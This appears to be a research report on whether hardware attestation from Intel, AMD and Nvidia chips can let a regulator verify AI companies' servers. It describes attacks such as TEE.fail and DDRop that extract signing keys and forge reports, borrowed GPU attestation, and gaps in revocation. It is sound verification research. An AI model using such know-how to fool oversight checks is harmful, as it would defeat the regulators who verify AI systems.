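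An AI regulator would face similar pressure. If it rejected every out-of-date server on the day of a disclosure, it could lose the ability to verify much of the industry until computer makers released updates. But if it made exceptions for those servers, they would also cover a company that had delayed its patches on purpose. Unlike CyberLink, the regulator could set a legal deadline for patching and inspect machines that miss it.

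### How much a patch restores

Defenders of SGX can point out that researchers found these flaws and that Intel fixed them. Anjuna, which sells enclave software, argues that Foreshadow strengthened the case for attestation. Foreshadow also threatened ordinary cloud servers, and attestation lets a customer confirm that a remote server has the patch. This is a good argument for customers whose provider wants to keep its machines secure, because their main risk is an overlooked update.

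SGX attestation is much weaker when the prover is the likely attacker. A company that wanted to deceive a regulator could extract a key before the patch arrived, or use a flaw it had found and kept secret. The attack might leave no evidence, since Van Bulck and colleagues say that Foreshadow leaves no trace in typical log files, and Borrello and colleagues warn that ÆPIC Leak might not either.

A patch also doesn't rule out forgery in reports that the regulator has already accepted. Suppose Larch-7 produced a valid report in March and researchers disclosed a flaw in its processor in August. The flaw already existed in March, so the company could have forged the report. The regulator would need other evidence to rely on it. This matters most for records of how a company trained a model, which a regulator may want to consult years later.

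New flaws also kept appearing. Van Schaik and colleagues list ten, disclosed between 2018 and 2023, that exposed enclave secrets and required new microcode. By February 2026, Intel had counted 21 TCB recoveries. A recovery can cover any security fix to the components that attestation relies on, so the count does not measure stolen keys, but it does show that recovery has become routine maintenance. Before Foreshadow, Costan and Devadas had concluded that a security-conscious developer "cannot in good conscience rely on SGX for secure remote computation". The later record supports that conclusion for a verifier facing a capable and hostile machine owner. It is less damaging for uses in which SGX is one defence among several, as SGX.Fail recommends.

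### SGX after the group-signature service

Intel closed its group-signature attestation service on 2 April 2025. It said that many of the products that used the service were past the end of their servicing lifetime, and that newer products supported only the per-machine scheme. Intel therefore no longer offers a service to check reports from machines that can produce only group signatures.

Intel still supports SGX on Xeon server processors and on some older desktop and laptop chips, and TDX still depends on it for signing.

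After a processor's standard servicing period ends, Intel may offer further fixes for a fee. At the end of the processor's servicing lifetime, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws, and from the next TCB recovery onwards it can no longer get a positive attestation result. An AI treaty that relied on attestation would need a similar rule for chips still in use after their manufacturer stops checking them for flaws.

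## Physical attacks on server processors and who holds the machine

Intel could fix Foreshadow and ÆPIC Leak with new microcode, even if the fixes took months to reach every machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access used cheap equipment to extract signing keys from fully patched Intel servers. No microcode update can stop this, because the weakness comes from the way Intel redesigned memory encryption for large servers.

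### What SGX gave up to protect more memory

A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, so someone who opens the machine can observe or interfere with that data in transit. Encryption hides the contents, but a physical attacker could still alter the encrypted data, or save an old copy and put it back later (a replay). The original SGX, on PCs, protected against reading, alteration and replay. It used a tree of counters, with the top level inside the processor, to detect altered or outdated data.

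*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tree took up memory and slowed programs down, because the processor had to keep fetching parts of it. Programmers had also started to put whole applications into enclaves, which required far more space. The redesign raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB, about 2,000 times as much, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). Each extra level of the tree multiplied the amount of protected memory by eight, so the old design would have needed roughly four more levels to reach the new limit.

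Johnson and colleagues, who are Intel engineers, removed the tree from the server version. Other checks still protect enclaves from malicious software, but the engineers' own comparison lists no protection against a physical attacker who alters or replays data. It lists data as protected from being read only if that attacker sees the encrypted data once, rather than watching it change.

This last condition follows from the type of encryption. The server version turns data *x* at address *a* into *c* = E(*k*, *a*, *x*), where *k* is the encryption key, so the same data at the same address always gives the same *c*. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer who works out which of the two encrypted values means "yes" can read every later answer without *k*. The PC version also included a value *v* that changed with every write, so *c* = E(*k*, *a*, *v*, *x*) differed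 each time.

Intel (2026) acknowledges in a technical paper that physical attackers can build such dictionaries. It suggests that programmers mix random values into sensitive data, but a value that never changes only makes the dictionary larger, and changing it on every write takes more storage. Some processors have an optional mode that checks whether anyone has altered the data. Intel rates this mode as partial protection against physical attackers, and neither it nor the default mode protects against physical replay.

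### Four attacks, and what they cost

Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment needed to observe a server's memory traffic. Their own equipment cost less than $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could buy it second-hand.

| Attack | Made public | Hardware affected | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | 3rd generation Intel Xeon | Under $1,000 | Signing key for SGX reports |
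| Battering RAM | 2025 | 3rd generation Intel Xeon; AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | 4th and 5th generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Signing key for SGX and TDX reports |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | "Low-cost" | Forged TDX reports |

WireTap and Battering RAM hit processors that use DDR4, an older type of memory. The later attacks TEE.fail and DDRop work on DDR5, the type in current servers, so a verifier can't assume that newer servers are safe.

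The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a blockchain that uses enclaves. The WireTap researchers demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks and joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report.

Battering RAM was the cheapest of the attacks with a published price. It requires only limited physical access to the server's motherboard, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers took part. Members of the same team had published BadRAM in 2024, an attack on AMD's protection that used $10 equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM worked despite them.

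TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine with the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's checks can return. The key is one step above the attestation key in the certificate chain, so they could certify their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX reports for software running outside any enclave. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes, while *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says it takes three.

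One of the forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard verification as UpToDate. A careful regulator would reject those measurements because they don't match the expected 9F3A, but whoever holds the key can sign 9F3A just as easily. The UpToDate status doesn't reveal the weakness, because it shows that a machine has every available patch, and no patch exists for this one. Intel's TCB recovery process therefore has no fix to distribute, and the machine stays vulnerable for as long as it is in use.

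The researchers also ran AI software without protection while presenting a valid Nvidia report that they had borrowed from another computer.

Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that an attacker can extract the attestation key itself on products that hold it in main memory, such as SGX and TDX. On AMD's newest servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys belonging to software inside a confidential virtual machine, not the attestation key. The virtual machine's attestation report could therefore be genuine while the server's owner read the secrets inside. For someone who wants to protect model weights, that is almost as bad as a forged report.

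*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that discards some of the data the processor sends to memory, rather than reading it, so that the processor later reads an old value as if it were current. The old value still decrypts correctly, and without replay protection the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the attack switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. It could also interfere with protected machines on AMD. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. The DDRop device is small, takes minutes to install and works at full speed, so an inspector would be less likely to detect it from the server's performance.

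### Physical attacks and the threat model

Neither vendor changed its position after TEE.fail. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Intel had disclosed the limitation by March 2021, when Johnson and colleagues first published their comparison.

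The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) argues that the attacks confirm that physical attacks should be excluded from the threat model, because they require possession of the running machine and specialised equipment. The argument about equipment is weak when the equipment costs less than €50, but possession is still a real obstacle for most attackers. The primer adds that AMD has begun to narrow the exclusion. AMD's current firmware checks for BadRAM's method at startup, and the attestation report shows that the check took place.

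Schneier takes the opposite view, that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against. Johnson and colleagues, who are Intel engineers, give him some support. They write that most companies offering cloud servers would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". A customer who heard this could reasonably assume that it covered the technicians who replace the memory.

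I think the exclusion is reasonable for some verifiers and not for others, depending on who holds the machine.

 

The exclusion of physical attacks matters little for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud provider. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to get equipment past all of this, install it on the right server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know about the attack, and any of them might reveal it. The provider also has a strong commercial reason to prevent such attacks.

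None of these obstacles applies when the prover owns the building. The AI company that runs Larch-7 employs the guards and already controls the operating system. It could spend days on an attack that takes only minutes, and nobody outside the company would see it. The attack that Intel and AMD exclude is therefore the one a regulator has most reason to worry about. If the company rents its servers, the regulator's position is closer to the bank's, provided the cloud provider has no stake in the result.

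Guards also don't help if a government can order the people inside to cooperate. The Ritual engineer notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The engineer suggests that such a letter could force a chip vendor to disclose signing keys, but calls the idea speculative. At least part of the premise is correct, since Johnson and colleagues confirm that Intel stores a copy of the root key from which it derives a processor's certifying key. Such an order would be one way to bring about the collusion between manufacturer and spy agency that Allen and colleagues describe.

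### BuilderNet and the move to approved operators

BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Whoever assembles a block can see customers' orders before they take effect and could profit by trading ahead of them, which is called front-running. BuilderNet uses TDX to keep its operators from doing this. Chuang and colleagues say BuilderNet processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract secret settings and front-run customers without detection.

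Flashbots, the organisation behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a laboratory. In the live system, operators must run their machines in approved cloud environments. BuilderNet checks their reports and also checks their network addresses against a list, so a forged report alone would not be enough to join.

This defence of BuilderNet is fair, but it also means that attestation alone was not protecting the live system. An AI oversight scheme that used TDX without similar control over operators would be as exposed as the laboratory copy.

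WireTap had recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary parties join as trusted machines. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already restricted its operators or began to do so, and none said it would stay open to anyone with a valid report. The problem extended beyond the networks that the researchers attacked directly, because a forged report also passed a test version of Automata's checking service, which many other blockchain projects use.

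A regulator can copy only part of this response. It can choose which machines' reports to accept, but unlike a blockchain network, it can't turn away operators it doesn't trust. It has to deal with whichever companies own the chips, including those most likely to cheat.

### The risk of accepting any genuine key

Many verifiers accept a report from any genuine chip that is up to date. Although every chip has its own key, these verifiers face the same odds of a leak as one that relies on an Android batch key. With the same illustrative inputs as for the phones (*n* = 100,000 chips, each with a probability *p* = 0.00001 of leaking its key), the chance of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, is again about 63%. Separate keys limit the damage only if the verifier checks which chip signed the report.

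If the verifier accepts only 1,000 listed chips, with the same *p*, the chance that at least one of their keys has leaked falls to about 1%. If it expects a report from one particular chip, the chance that this chip's key has leaked is 0.001%.

These figures assume that leaks happen by accident. A company that wants to cheat can buy a server and extract the key in its own laboratory. If the verifier accepts any key, the company needs to succeed only once, so the real risk could be close to 100% however careful other owners are.

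A list removes this option, but it doesn't keep *p* low for the chips on it. If the dishonest company holds the 1,000 listed chips and has even a 1% chance of extracting the key from each, the chance of at least one leak is more than 99.99%. The listed machines therefore also need physical protection.

The Ritual engineer also notes that adding operators makes results more trustworthy but secrets less safe. If five independent operators each have a 10% chance of being dishonest and all hold the same secret, the chance that at least one can leak it is about 41%. If they all run the same computation and the verifier compares their results, a false result escapes notice only if all five are dishonest and agree on it, which has a chance of at most 0.001%.

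### Lists of known machines

A list works because Intel and AMD processors have permanent identifiers that a verifier can link to a report. Suppose the processor in Larch-7 has the identifier 70C2, and the company extracts a key from a spare server whose processor has the identifier 8E15. The company can use that key to forge a report with the right measurement and the regulator's random number. But the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to 8E15, and the company cannot change that without the manufacturer's signature. The regulator checks for 70C2 and rejects the report.

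The idea is older than the attacks. In June 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) warned that users had to trust the physical location of confidential virtual machines, although attestation gave no details about it. Several schemes now try to supply this information:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | Google | Covers only Google's machines |
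| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | Designed for SGX and TDX |
| AMD's provider keys | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Not open to owners in general |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation the verifier trusts | Assumes that organisation protects its machines |
| Proof of Cloud registry | An alliance of several organisations | Slow and costly to add machines |

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how a customer can look up a processor's identifier in a public registry and find the zone where the machine is. Before this lookup was available, according to the Ritual engineer, anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server in a basement and get a report that looked the same as one from a Google data centre. Flashbots has added the check to its verification software but would prefer Intel's scheme because any hosting company could adopt it. Google's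 registry would help a regulator inspect a company that rents Google's servers, but it would add little to an inspection of Google itself.

Intel's ownership endorsements have a similar weakness. The owner signs a statement that a processor belongs to it, so the verifier learns whose machine produced the report. This helps if the owner is a cloud provider the verifier trusts, but a dishonest AI company could truthfully endorse its own servers and then attack them.

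Sakurai's TEE Anchor applies the same approach to Intel, AMD and Arm processors. An organisation issues a certificate for each of its chips and can withdraw it without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about five milliseconds, so speed is no reason to leave it out. But Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, so it again does not cover a dishonest owner.

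The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what a regulator needs, because the owner does not vouch for itself. Several organisations jointly manage a signed registry that links processor identifiers to physical locations, and a majority must approve each addition. The Ritual engineer reports that only the lowest of three planned levels was operating. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The highest level, continuous monitoring, did not exist yet. Witnessing every processor doesn't scale well, though a regulator with legal powers and a few large data centres to inspect might find it easier than a volunteer alliance.

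The paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes replacing some of this work with a second security chip, a TPM, that identifies the data centre. The alliance has adopted the method for its middle level. Sakurai objects that the verifier must then depend on the TPM as well, and that researchers have broken TPMs without physical access.

An AI regulator could keep its own list and have inspectors record each processor's identifier when the company installs it. The company might have extracted the key by then, so the inspectors would need to have the machine generate new keys first. Sakurai recommends such a reset when an organisation deploys a server, and Intel provides one for SGX. The regulator would still need seals, cameras or frequent visits, because someone could install a device like DDRop's within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

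## Whether a GPU's report belongs to the machine that presents it

An inspector who records the processor in Larch-7 as 70C2 still knows nothing about the GPUs, which do most of the AI work. AI servers usually contain several GPUs alongside the main processor, and Nvidia's GPUs produce their own attestation reports. A regulator therefore needs to know that the processor's report and the GPUs' reports come from the same server. In 2025, researchers showed that Nvidia's reports did not establish this. They got a false claim about a GPU through verification without extracting any key from Nvidia's hardware.

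### How an Nvidia GPU proves what it is

Nvidia publishes only a general description of its attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the details for the H100 from patents, driver code and experiments. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The factory burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into fuses in the chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.
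2. When the GPU starts, it checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.
3. The GPU combines the fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive its attestation key. It then uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.
4. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report with that number and a set of measurements.
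5. The software checks the certificate chain and the signature, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
6. It downloads Nvidia's list of correct measurements for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
7. If everything matches, the virtual machine can declare the GPU ready and start sending it work.

Step 3 ties the attestation key to the firmware. If *s* is the fused secret and *f* the firmware's measurements, the attestation key is *a* = D(*s*, *f*), where D is the derivation function. If the firmware is altered, its measurements become *f*′ and the key becomes D(*s*, *f*′), so altered firmware can't obtain the approved version's key. Intel's processors derive keys from a security version number for a similar reason.

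The chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for the attestation key and the device identity key, and the driver supplies the other three, which lead up to Nvidia's root. The checking software replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case somebody has tampered with the driver.

A key is probably harder to extract from a GPU than from an Intel server. The GPU's memory is in the same package as the chip, so there is no memory slot for the kind of device used in the TEE.fail attack. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package would have a high chance of destroying the chip.

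But outsiders can't examine much of the design. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents name different components as the one that performs attestation. Gu and colleagues don't think the discrepancy matters for security, because both components are inside the protected part of the GPU. They did find a flaw in the link between the processor and the GPU, which they reported to Nvidia. Nvidia encrypts the commands that pass over the link, but not most of the accompanying bookkeeping data, so a hostile machine owner could follow the commands' progress and perhaps disturb their order.

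### Why the GPU's report needs the processor's report

A GPU's report covers the chip, its firmware and its driver, but does not identify the AI program. That program starts in the confidential virtual machine, which then sends code and data to the GPU over an encrypted channel. The regulator would therefore find the measurement 9F3A in the processor's report, not the GPU's. Intel (2026) likewise says in the documentation for Trust Authority, its attestation service, that a GPU on its own is not a complete enclave and that customers should check both devices.

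Suppose the processor's report states that a virtual machine on 70C2 is running 9F3A, and a GPU's report states that GPU 5B01 is genuine and has approved firmware. Both statements could be true even if 5B01 is in another building, so the regulator also needs to know that the virtual machine on 70C2 is using 5B01.

Normally, the software in the virtual machine supplies this link. It checks the GPU before sending it anything, and the processor can measure the code that does the checking. A regulator who trusts the processor's report can then infer that the GPU passed. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. A measured component of the virtual machine requests the GPU's report and sends it with the processor's report to a central service. The service marks the virtual machine and its GPUs as attested, and later releases decryption keys to the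 AI program if the program passes a separate check.

This inference depends on the processor's report being genuine. If a company forged that report with an extracted Intel key, perhaps no measured software checked a GPU. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can physically probe the server's memory, an attack Intel does not promise to resist.

### The borrowed report

Chuang and colleagues tested what happens when the processor's report is false. They used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network that lets developers run existing software in TDX virtual machines with few changes. They could forge the processor's report with the signing key they had extracted from an Intel server. For the GPU, they presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own machine.

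The deception worked for two applications on dstack, a host for programmers' notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any enclave protection. A user of the language-model service could have checked the evidence, concluded that the hardware would keep a conversation private, and sent it to an operator who could read everything.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, explains that the GPU's report was vulnerable because nothing in it tied it to a particular virtual machine. The researchers said, "we don't even own a GPU to begin with". Phones have the same general weakness, since a modified phone can pass a request to a different device and present that device's answer as its own.

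The regulator's usual checks would not expose a borrowed report. The GPU that signed it is genuine and its key is still secret, so the certificate chain is valid and Nvidia has no leaked key to revoke. A fresh random number doesn't help either, because the distant GPU can sign that too.

For the most part, the GPU finding adds little to the privacy risk, because the demonstration also depended on a stolen Intel key. The user's data passes through the virtual machine before it reaches the GPU, so whoever controls a fake virtual machine can read it anyway. But a regulator might also want the GPU's report as independent evidence of what hardware a company is using. If the report were tied to one machine, a company with a stolen Intel key would still need a genuine GPU in each server that it claimed had one. With borrowed reports, it could make the claim about servers that have no Nvidia GPU.

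### Nvidia's response and a 2026 draft

Nvidia told Goodin in October 2025 that it knew of the research. It said physical controls reduce the risk that such attacks pose to GPUs, in addition to protections such as Intel TDX. It promised more details after publication. In practice, this is close to Intel's and AMD's position, and it has the same weakness when the company under inspection owns the building.

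Goodin writes that all three chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. But Nvidia's own white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), excludes only sophisticated physical attacks and sets the goal that devices attached to the server's memory wiring "cannot leak data or code". TEE.fail used such a device two months later. The white paper leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the processor makers, so Nvidia's goal depends on a guarantee that Intel and AMD do not give.

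Staff at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have since proposed a way to report whether the devices belong together. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for the results of checking a TDX virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. One field records whether the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft, a service is expected to release secrets only after a verifier has established that everything is bound and trusted.

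This addresses the right problem, but the field is optional, and the draft does not specify what proof a verifier needs before entering "true". A careful regulator would treat "unknown" or a missing field as a failure. The sample result in the May version also gives a positive overall verdict to a server whose Intel status is "OutOfDate", so a regulator would need to read the detailed results as well as the verdict. Kostal and colleagues kept the optional field in their July revision. The draft has not been adopted as a standard.

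### What binding would require

**Shared identities.** Each report could identify the other device. The processor's report would list GPU 5B01, and the GPU's report would list processor 70C2. Products already have most of the identifiers this would need. Kostal and colleagues propose a format with a field for a number that identifies one physical TDX server. In Intel's sample results, every GPU has its own identifier, but the entry for a GPU does not identify a processor.

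A regulator who receives one signed document with results for a processor and a GPU can't assume that the two are in the same machine. Intel's service collects evidence from each separately. It checks the processor's evidence itself, normally sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service, and combines the two results in one signed document. According to Intel, the GPU can be on a local or a remote server.

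When the GPU's driver starts, the virtual machine and the GPU exchange messages to agree on a secret key. The processor and the GPU could each include a hash of those messages in their signed reports. The regulator would compare the two hashes and reject the reports if the hashes differed. A GPU in another building that took no part in the exchange would not have the right hash to sign.

The encrypted channel already exists on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and on the newer Blackwell generation. A TDX report also has 64 bytes for custom data, enough for a hash. The difficulty is on the GPU's side, because the reports that the TEE.fail researchers borrowed were not linked to a virtual machine in this way.

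TDISP, a newer standard, lets a GPU join the virtual machine's protected area directly over an encrypted connection, but both the processor and the GPU must support it. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that this support was not yet shipping for the system they tested. TDISP should strengthen the connection inside the server, but a distant regulator would still need signed evidence of that connection.

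A June 2026 draft at the IETF (2026) describes another option, in which a lead device checks an attached device and repackages that device's claims. If the lead device were on the processor's side, the regulator would have only one statement to check, but couldn't trust it if the company had stolen the processor's key.

A signed channel has a similar limit, because it would show that 5B01 shares a key with whoever is at the other end, but not that they are running a genuine confidential virtual machine. It would stop a company from presenting a distant GPU's report as its own, but it would not fix the problem of a leaked Intel key.

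**A register of chips and servers.** An inspector could record that the server with processor 70C2 contains GPUs 5B01 to 5B08. If the company then presented a report from GPU 3D77 for that server, the regulator would reject it, even though the report was genuine. The register could use the identifiers that GPUs already have, so Nvidia wouldn't need to change its reports. A regulator could also notice if the same GPU appeared in reports about two servers.

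Someone other than the chipmakers would have to provide the register. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that processor vendors provide isolation and measurement but don't state who physically controls the hardware. The lists that blockchain projects adopted after TEE.fail cover processors, so a regulator would probably have to add the GPUs itself. Any seals or repeat visits would also have to cover the GPUs, because Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the machine's owner can remove GPUs or reassign them between virtual machines.

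| Requirement | Available in 2026 | What a regulator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identities | Separate identifiers for servers and GPUs | Signed reports that name both devices |
| A channel both devices sign | An encrypted channel between the virtual machine and the GPU | A GPU report that identifies the channel |
| A register of chips and servers | Registers of processors | GPUs listed with their servers, and checks that nobody has moved them |

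A register and a signed channel would work best together. The register lists the chips that should be in Larch-7, and the channel shows which of them are communicating during the check.

### Eight GPUs in a server and thousands in a cluster

Large models need more than one GPU, and according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one confidential virtual machine can now use up to eight. Older descriptions of Nvidia's technology often give a limit of one. That limit applied to the test server that Gu and colleagues used, which had eight H100s but could not protect them as a group. When a virtual machine uses several GPUs, Blackwell encrypts the data that passes directly between them, but Hopper does not. Red Hat (2026) says that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, will also support confidential computing.

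In their paper, dated June 2026, Asad and Grunseid measured how much this protection slows down eight Blackwell B200 GPUs in one server. They ran the same work on the same hardware with the protection on and off:

| Work | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|
| Running a large model on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software settings | 30% to 40% |
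| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and the server has to encrypt all of that traffic. One training run that used a less precise number format took 24% longer. Software settings may also help explain why Schambach and colleagues found much larger reductions in output, between 35% and 63%, when they turned on protection on a single H200.

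These measurements weaken the argument that protected hardware is too slow for serious AI work, at least within one server. They are not evidence that the protection is secure, because Asad and Grunseid assumed it was and did not test attestation.

The draft by Kostal and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia does not yet fit this arrangement. They assume that each GPU keeps the secrets it receives to itself and doesn't share confidential data directly with other GPUs. When a model is spread over eight GPUs, they have to share such data. Kostal and colleagues also assume that the set of GPUs stays the same after setup, and they require a new attestation if it changes.

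A cluster is much harder to verify. Companies train the largest models on thousands of GPUs in many servers, but Intel limits each attestation request to eight GPUs, so a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need at least 1,250 requests. Even if every request succeeded, the results would not show that the servers had worked on the same training run or that the company had disclosed every server.

The slowdown could also be larger in a cluster. GPUs in different servers normally send data straight to the network hardware. Asad and Grunseid explain that protected mode blocks this shortcut, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. On their system, the encrypted path between a processor and a GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes per second. They did not measure transfers between servers, so the 10% to 13% figure for training may not hold for a whole cluster.

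A register would also take more work to maintain. It would need 10,000 entries to link 10,000 GPUs to their servers, and every repair that moved or replaced a GPU would make an entry wrong. If the regulator rejected every mismatch, honest companies would fail inspections after routine maintenance. But letting companies correct their own entries would allow a dishonest one to register a borrowed GPU. The regulator would therefore need to confirm replacements independently, for example by inspecting a random sample of them.

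## Revoking a leaked key: late, partial or impossible

A regulator can use a register of chips to reject reports from machines that are not on it. But if the company extracts the key from a listed machine such as Larch-7, its forged reports will have the right identifier and pass this check. To stop them, the manufacturer has to revoke the key, and the regulator has to learn about the revocation before it accepts another forgery.

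### From the leak to the last accepted forgery

Revocation takes four steps:

1. Somebody notices the leak and tells the manufacturer.
2. The manufacturer decides to revoke the key.
3. The manufacturer publishes a revocation list that includes it.
4. The verifier fetches the new list and starts rejecting reports signed with the key.

The exposure window runs from the leak to the end of step 4, during which a verifier would still accept a forged report. Its length is *W* = *n* + *d* + *p* + *v*, where *n* is the time to notice the leak, *d* the time to decide, *p* the time to publish, and *v* the time the verifier takes to fetch and enforce the list.

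Suppose the company extracts Larch-7's key and uses it to sign reports for several unregistered servers:

| Date | Event | Days added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company extracts the key | 0 |
| 30 April | Another regulator notices one key signing reports from two cities | 60 |
| 5 May | The manufacturer decides to revoke the key | 5 |
| 6 May | The manufacturer publishes the new list | 1 |
| 4 June | The regulator's stored list expires and it fetches the new one | 29 |

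The regulator had last downloaded a list on 5 May, one day too early, and that copy was valid for 30 days, so the window is 95 days. Fetching a new list every day would have cut the window to at most 67 days, but the regulator could not have removed the first 60 days by handling its lists differently.

The last delay also depends on how often the regulator asks for reports. If it checks a server once and then trusts it for a month, it may keep trusting the server for weeks after fetching a list that would have exposed it.

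In Intel's system, the party under inspection may control part of this delay. Intel's *Cache Management Flows* explains that a data centre's owner can run a server that stores certificates, revocation lists and other verification data, and that the owner must set the policy for refreshing them. In offline mode, this server can't fetch anything from Intel, so an administrator has to load new lists by hand. An AI company that ran such a server could leave an old list in place until it expired.

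The company could not alter the list, because Intel signs it. According to an Intel specification (2020), each list also has a serial number, an issue date and a date for the next update. A regulator could fetch the lists from Intel itself, or at least reject any list with a lower serial number than the latest.

Honest operators can cause the same delay by accident. Intel lets them keep older status data to have more time to patch, but the revocation lists are part of the same stored data, so an operator who postpones the whole refresh also postpones any new revocations.

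### Google's policy on leaked keys

Google's position on revocation has become less absolute. When Barnes and Willden announced a new revocation system in 2019, they wrote that affected keys "must be immediately revoked". Until then, each certificate had contained the address of a revocation list, but they had found this too inflexible. Google replaced it with one list at a fixed address, which shows only keys with a problem. Keys on the list are either revoked permanently or suspended temporarily.

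Under its current policy on Android Developers, Google can revoke any leaked key but does not promise to do so immediately. It typically acts within several days of discovering a leak. It usually waits longer if it can securely give the affected phones new keys, and it also considers how many phones a revocation would affect. The policy sets no maximum delay, so a bank can't use it to calculate how long it could be exposed to a leaked key.

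Those several days also start only when Google discovers the leak. Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestation data from phones in use, searching social media and other public sites, and receiving reports from security researchers.

### The cost to honest devices

Both of Google's reasons for waiting to revoke a leaked key concern people whose phones haven't been tampered with. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out that these people lose every service that depends on attestation when Google revokes their key. The services it lists include Digital Car Key, which lets a phone unlock a car.

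This trade-off can be written as a rule. Let *F* be the expected harm from the forgeries that revocation would prevent, *N* the number of honest devices that use the key, and *c* the average cost to each of losing it. The manufacturer should revoke the key when

*F* > *N* × *c*.

Suppose that losing attestation costs a phone's owner $20 in time and inconvenience, and that a thief with a leaked key would do $50,000 worth of damage:

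| | Batch key | Key for one device |
|---|---|---|
| Honest devices affected | 100,000 | 1 |
| Cost of revoking | $2,000,000 | $20 |
| Harm from forgeries | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Decision under the rule | Keep the key | Revoke it |

A thief can do the same harm with a key from either column, because most services accept any genuine key and either one can be used to forge unlimited reports. Sharing a key among more phones makes revoking it more disruptive without reducing the damage a thief can do.

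The rule also determines how much evidence a manufacturer needs before revoking a key. If there is only a 1% chance that the key has leaked, the expected harm falls to $500, which is still far more than $20, so the manufacturer should revoke a single device's key on slight suspicion. Before revoking a batch key, it needs strong evidence of a leak and reason to expect serious damage. Suspending the key can make sense while it investigates, though legitimate phones stop working with these services in the meantime.

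Waiting to revoke a leaked key can be reasonable if the phones that use it can get new keys. Suppose forgeries cost $5,000 a day and replacing the keys takes 14 days. Waiting then adds $70,000 in fraud but avoids $2 million in harm to honest owners. This may be why Google usually delays in such cases. Many older phones can't replace their factory keys, so Google has to either let the forgeries continue or harm the phones' honest owners.

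This rule works best if one party bears both costs. Google doesn't, because phone owners would complain to it about a revocation, while banks would pay for most of the fraud. But a bank doesn't have to wait for Google. A-SIT Plus notes that a service can keep its own revocation list in addition to Google's, for example to block a key during an incident. If only 200 of the bank's customers have phones from the affected batch, rejecting the key costs them $4,000 in total. The bank should then reject the key, even if Google is right to leave it valid for everyone else.

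With one key per chip, as on Intel and AMD servers, a revocation should affect one machine. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for attesting industrial controllers, tested this by revoking one identity in groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Each revocation affected only the revoked identity.

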